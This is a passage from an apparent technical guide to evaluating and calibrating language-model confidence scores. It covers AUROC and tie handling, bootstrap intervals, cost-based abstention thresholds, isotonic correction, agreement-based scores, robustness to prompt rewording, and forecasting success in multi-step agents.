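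### Step 4: report ranking and calibration separately

A test needs both a ranking measure and a calibration measure, but even the two together can miss a serious fault. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depends only on how hard the question is, not on the answer, and it had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score can help decide which questions to leave unanswered, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question, such as 1912 and 1913. To detect this fault, the test has to compare the scores of right and wrong answers to the same question.

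Users have as little choice of threshold with agreement rates from a few samples as with saturated confidence ratings. With five samples, the rate can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If the answers with full agreement aren't accurate enough, the user can't set a higher threshold.

Ties also affect the measures. AUROC should count a tie as half:

AUROC = p(right answer scores higher) + ½ × p(tie)

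Sethi found that handling ties correctly raised the AUROC of a four-sample agreement score from 0.870 to 0.919. Ties also affected the accuracy measured on the same 50 problems. The 30 answers with the highest agreement were 100% accurate, but the cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers, and the program kept whichever came first in the file. A different order could have lowered the accuracy to 96.7%.

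In the test with DeepSeek, three extra samples all matched the original answer on 58 of the 60 problems. On the other two, the original answer was wrong, so both answers ranked below every right answer. Two more wrong answers were among the 58 and tied with all the right ones. The AUROC was (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.75, and it depended entirely on the two problems where the samples didn't all match.

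An interval shows this fragility. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws questions from the test set at random with replacement, recomputes the measure, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For those 60 problems, the interval ran from 0.5 to 1, so the data was consistent with both guessing and perfect performance. The bootstrap fails when a test contains no errors, because every new draw also contains none. In that case, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for n answers is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 3% for 100 answers and 11% for 26.

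### Step 5: correct the scores and set a threshold

The threshold should come from the costs of each outcome. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 4 and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 0.8, so the program should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. In the bridge example, answering "1912" with a calibrated confidence of 0.45 would lose 1.75 on average.

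The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. A correction can bring that about, using labelled questions that play no part in the final test. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of right answers among similar scores, and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher score would otherwise get a lower value. These invented results for 400 answers show how it works:

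| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 85% | 60 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 200 | 156 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 100 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Answering everything would earn 306 − 4 × 94, or −70. The threshold of 0.8 on the stated numbers accepts the bottom three rows and earns −30, still worse than never answering. The same threshold on the corrected numbers accepts only the last row and earns 65. That figure comes from the questions used to fit the correction, so it needs confirming on new ones.

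The corrected values are estimates. The 95% interval for the last row is about 0.86 to 0.97, safely above the threshold. The interval for the row above it is 0.72 to 0.83, so testing more labelled questions might show that those answers are worth giving.

Abstaining may also be worth something, for instance if a person then handles the question. If handing it over is worth 0.5 on average after costs, the threshold for answering rises to 4.5/5, or 0.9. Lin and colleagues point out that the best questions to hand over are those where the person is expected to do better than the model by more than the cost of asking, and these aren't always the ones the model is least sure of.

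### Learning agreement from one extra sample

Collecting labels takes a lot of work, and drawing dozens of samples for every question takes a lot of compute. The method of Zollo and colleagues avoids both by learning to predict the agreement rate from one answer. If a model's answer has an agreement rate of 0.45, a second sample matches it 45% of the time. One match or mismatch is almost useless for estimating the rate for a single question, but over a hundred questions with similar scores, the share of matches estimates their average agreement rate.

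The program draws two answers to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions and records whether they match. Isotonic regression then relates the first answer's score to the share of matches. In use, each new question needs only one answer. The score can be an existing one, such as the average token probability, or a new one from a probe trained to predict matches. Over 36 combinations of model and question set, each with 400 questions for fitting, the results were:

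| Score | Answers per new question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by matches | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Probe trained on one extra sample per question | 1 | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Probe trained on four extra samples per question | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Probe trained and corrected with right-or-wrong labels | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
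| Agreement among 100 samples | About 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

The match data gave good calibration with little computation, but lost most of repeated sampling's advantage in ranking answers. Someone who mainly wants to find the most likely mistakes still has reason to sample more, at least for borderline questions. A user with 400 labelled questions would do better to train a probe on them. This doesn't require access to the model's activations, because a probe on another model's representation of the question and answer did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.705.

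Zollo and colleagues prove that, as the number of questions grows, the corrected score approaches calibration with respect to agreement, not correctness. Halving their error bound takes more than 64 times as many questions. If a model gives wrong answers with 95% agreement, the method learns to give them a score of 0.95. The calibration error of the corrected token probabilities was 0.045 on mathematics and 0.094 on the other questions, where agreement was a poorer guide to correctness.

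### Step 6: retest when something changes

A threshold belongs to the exact prompt, topic and model used to set it. Rewording a request for confidence can push answers across the threshold, as Meyer and colleagues found. Xia and colleagues varied the instruction to answer instead, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidences only where the answer kept its meaning:

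robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings

They also measured sensitivity, which is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. These are their averages for TriviaQA:

| Score | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.08 |
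| Probe that reads the answer | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.96 | 0.00 |

A robustness of 0.95 means that the confidence typically varies by 0.05, for example from 0.78 to 0.83. Stated confidence looks the most robust, but its low sensitivity suggests that this is partly because the model writes the same high number for almost everything. A score that never changed would have a perfect robustness of 1. High sensitivity isn't always good either, because two wrong answers with different meanings should both get low confidence.

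A correction can make calibration worse on new topics. When Zollo and colleagues fitted and tested on the same set of mathematics problems, correcting token probabilities by matches lowered the calibration error from 0.102 to 0.045. When they fitted on one set and tested on another, the correction raised the error from 0.101 to 0.140. The version with a trained probe lowered it only slightly, from 0.101 to 0.095.

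A team should run the same test after every model update, using a fixed set of labelled questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists changes that can stop an existing program from working, but an update can also make the old threshold wrong while the program keeps running. The team should track the share of answers above the threshold and the share of those that are right. It also helps to record the exact model version and the provider, because the weights behind a model's name on a reselling service may change.

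### When the model acts over many steps

An agent is a program in which a model takes a series of actions, such as searching or running code, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Multiplying its confidences in the separate steps looks like an easy way to estimate whether the whole task will succeed, but Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. The product is 0.25. If both succeed or fail together, the true chance is 0.5, and if one succeeds exactly when the other fails, it is 0. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

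p(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated how often Qwen3.5-9B got through the first 20 steps in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The product was 0.490, but all 20 steps succeeded in 62.2% of runs. Multiplying the model's own step confidences has a second problem, because small errors in them compound.

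After each step, the models also estimated their chance of completing the task:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Average forecast minus success rate, steps 1 to 10 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Average forecast minus success rate, steps 41 to 50 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
| AUROC of the forecast | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of the number of steps taken | 0.755 | 0.768 |

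Successful runs tend to end early, so a run that reaches step 45 is probably failing, but the forecasts of success didn't fall enough to reflect this. The step count alone predicted failure much better than the forecasts did. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because they tended to be higher in runs that failed.

The step count is not always the better predictor. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, where runs averaged fewer than three steps, the step count ranked runs no better than guessing, and the stated forecast did better. Agents were overconfident late in a run in all four combinations of model and task. An agent's confidence should therefore outperform a step count before anyone relies on it. The comparison must use the steps taken so far, because the final length is unknown during the run and can reveal the outcome.

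A single correction fitted to all steps can hide these problems. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, forecasts were too low early in a run and too high late. Isotonic regression over all steps cut the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama in ALFWorld, the same method cut the error from 0.650 to below 0.001 by giving nearly every run the same forecast. Calibration should therefore be checked separately at early and late steps. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs, since all the steps in a run share one outcome.

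The timing of a warning also matters, because even an accurate one may come too late to help if it arrives near the end of a run. In the Qwen3.5-9B runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through, and the model's average confidence in that action was 86%. Only 10% of those runs succeeded.

A score that identifies failing runs doesn't necessarily help the agent succeed. Sethi had Qwen2.5-3B attempt 30 tasks in a simple simulated house, with and without a check that reworded the prompt and made a new attempt when the answers disagreed. Agreement across wordings ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.990. Yet the agent completed the same 11 tasks either way, and the check raised the average number of calls per task from 5.9 to 26.9. What matters for a retry is

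average gain per retry = e × r − (1 − e) × h

where e is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r is the chance that a retry fixes a wrong answer, and h is the chance that it spoils a right one. If 60% of flagged answers are wrong, a retry fixes 20% of those and spoils 10% of the right ones, the gain is 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.08 right answers per retry, before the cost of the extra calls. A perfect detector makes e equal to 1, but if r is 0, the retries achieve nothing.

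A test should also record how often the rule takes effect. In Sethi's larger test with DeepSeek, three such checks replaced no answers on the 60 GSM8K problems, so the results couldn't show whether replacing answers would have helped.
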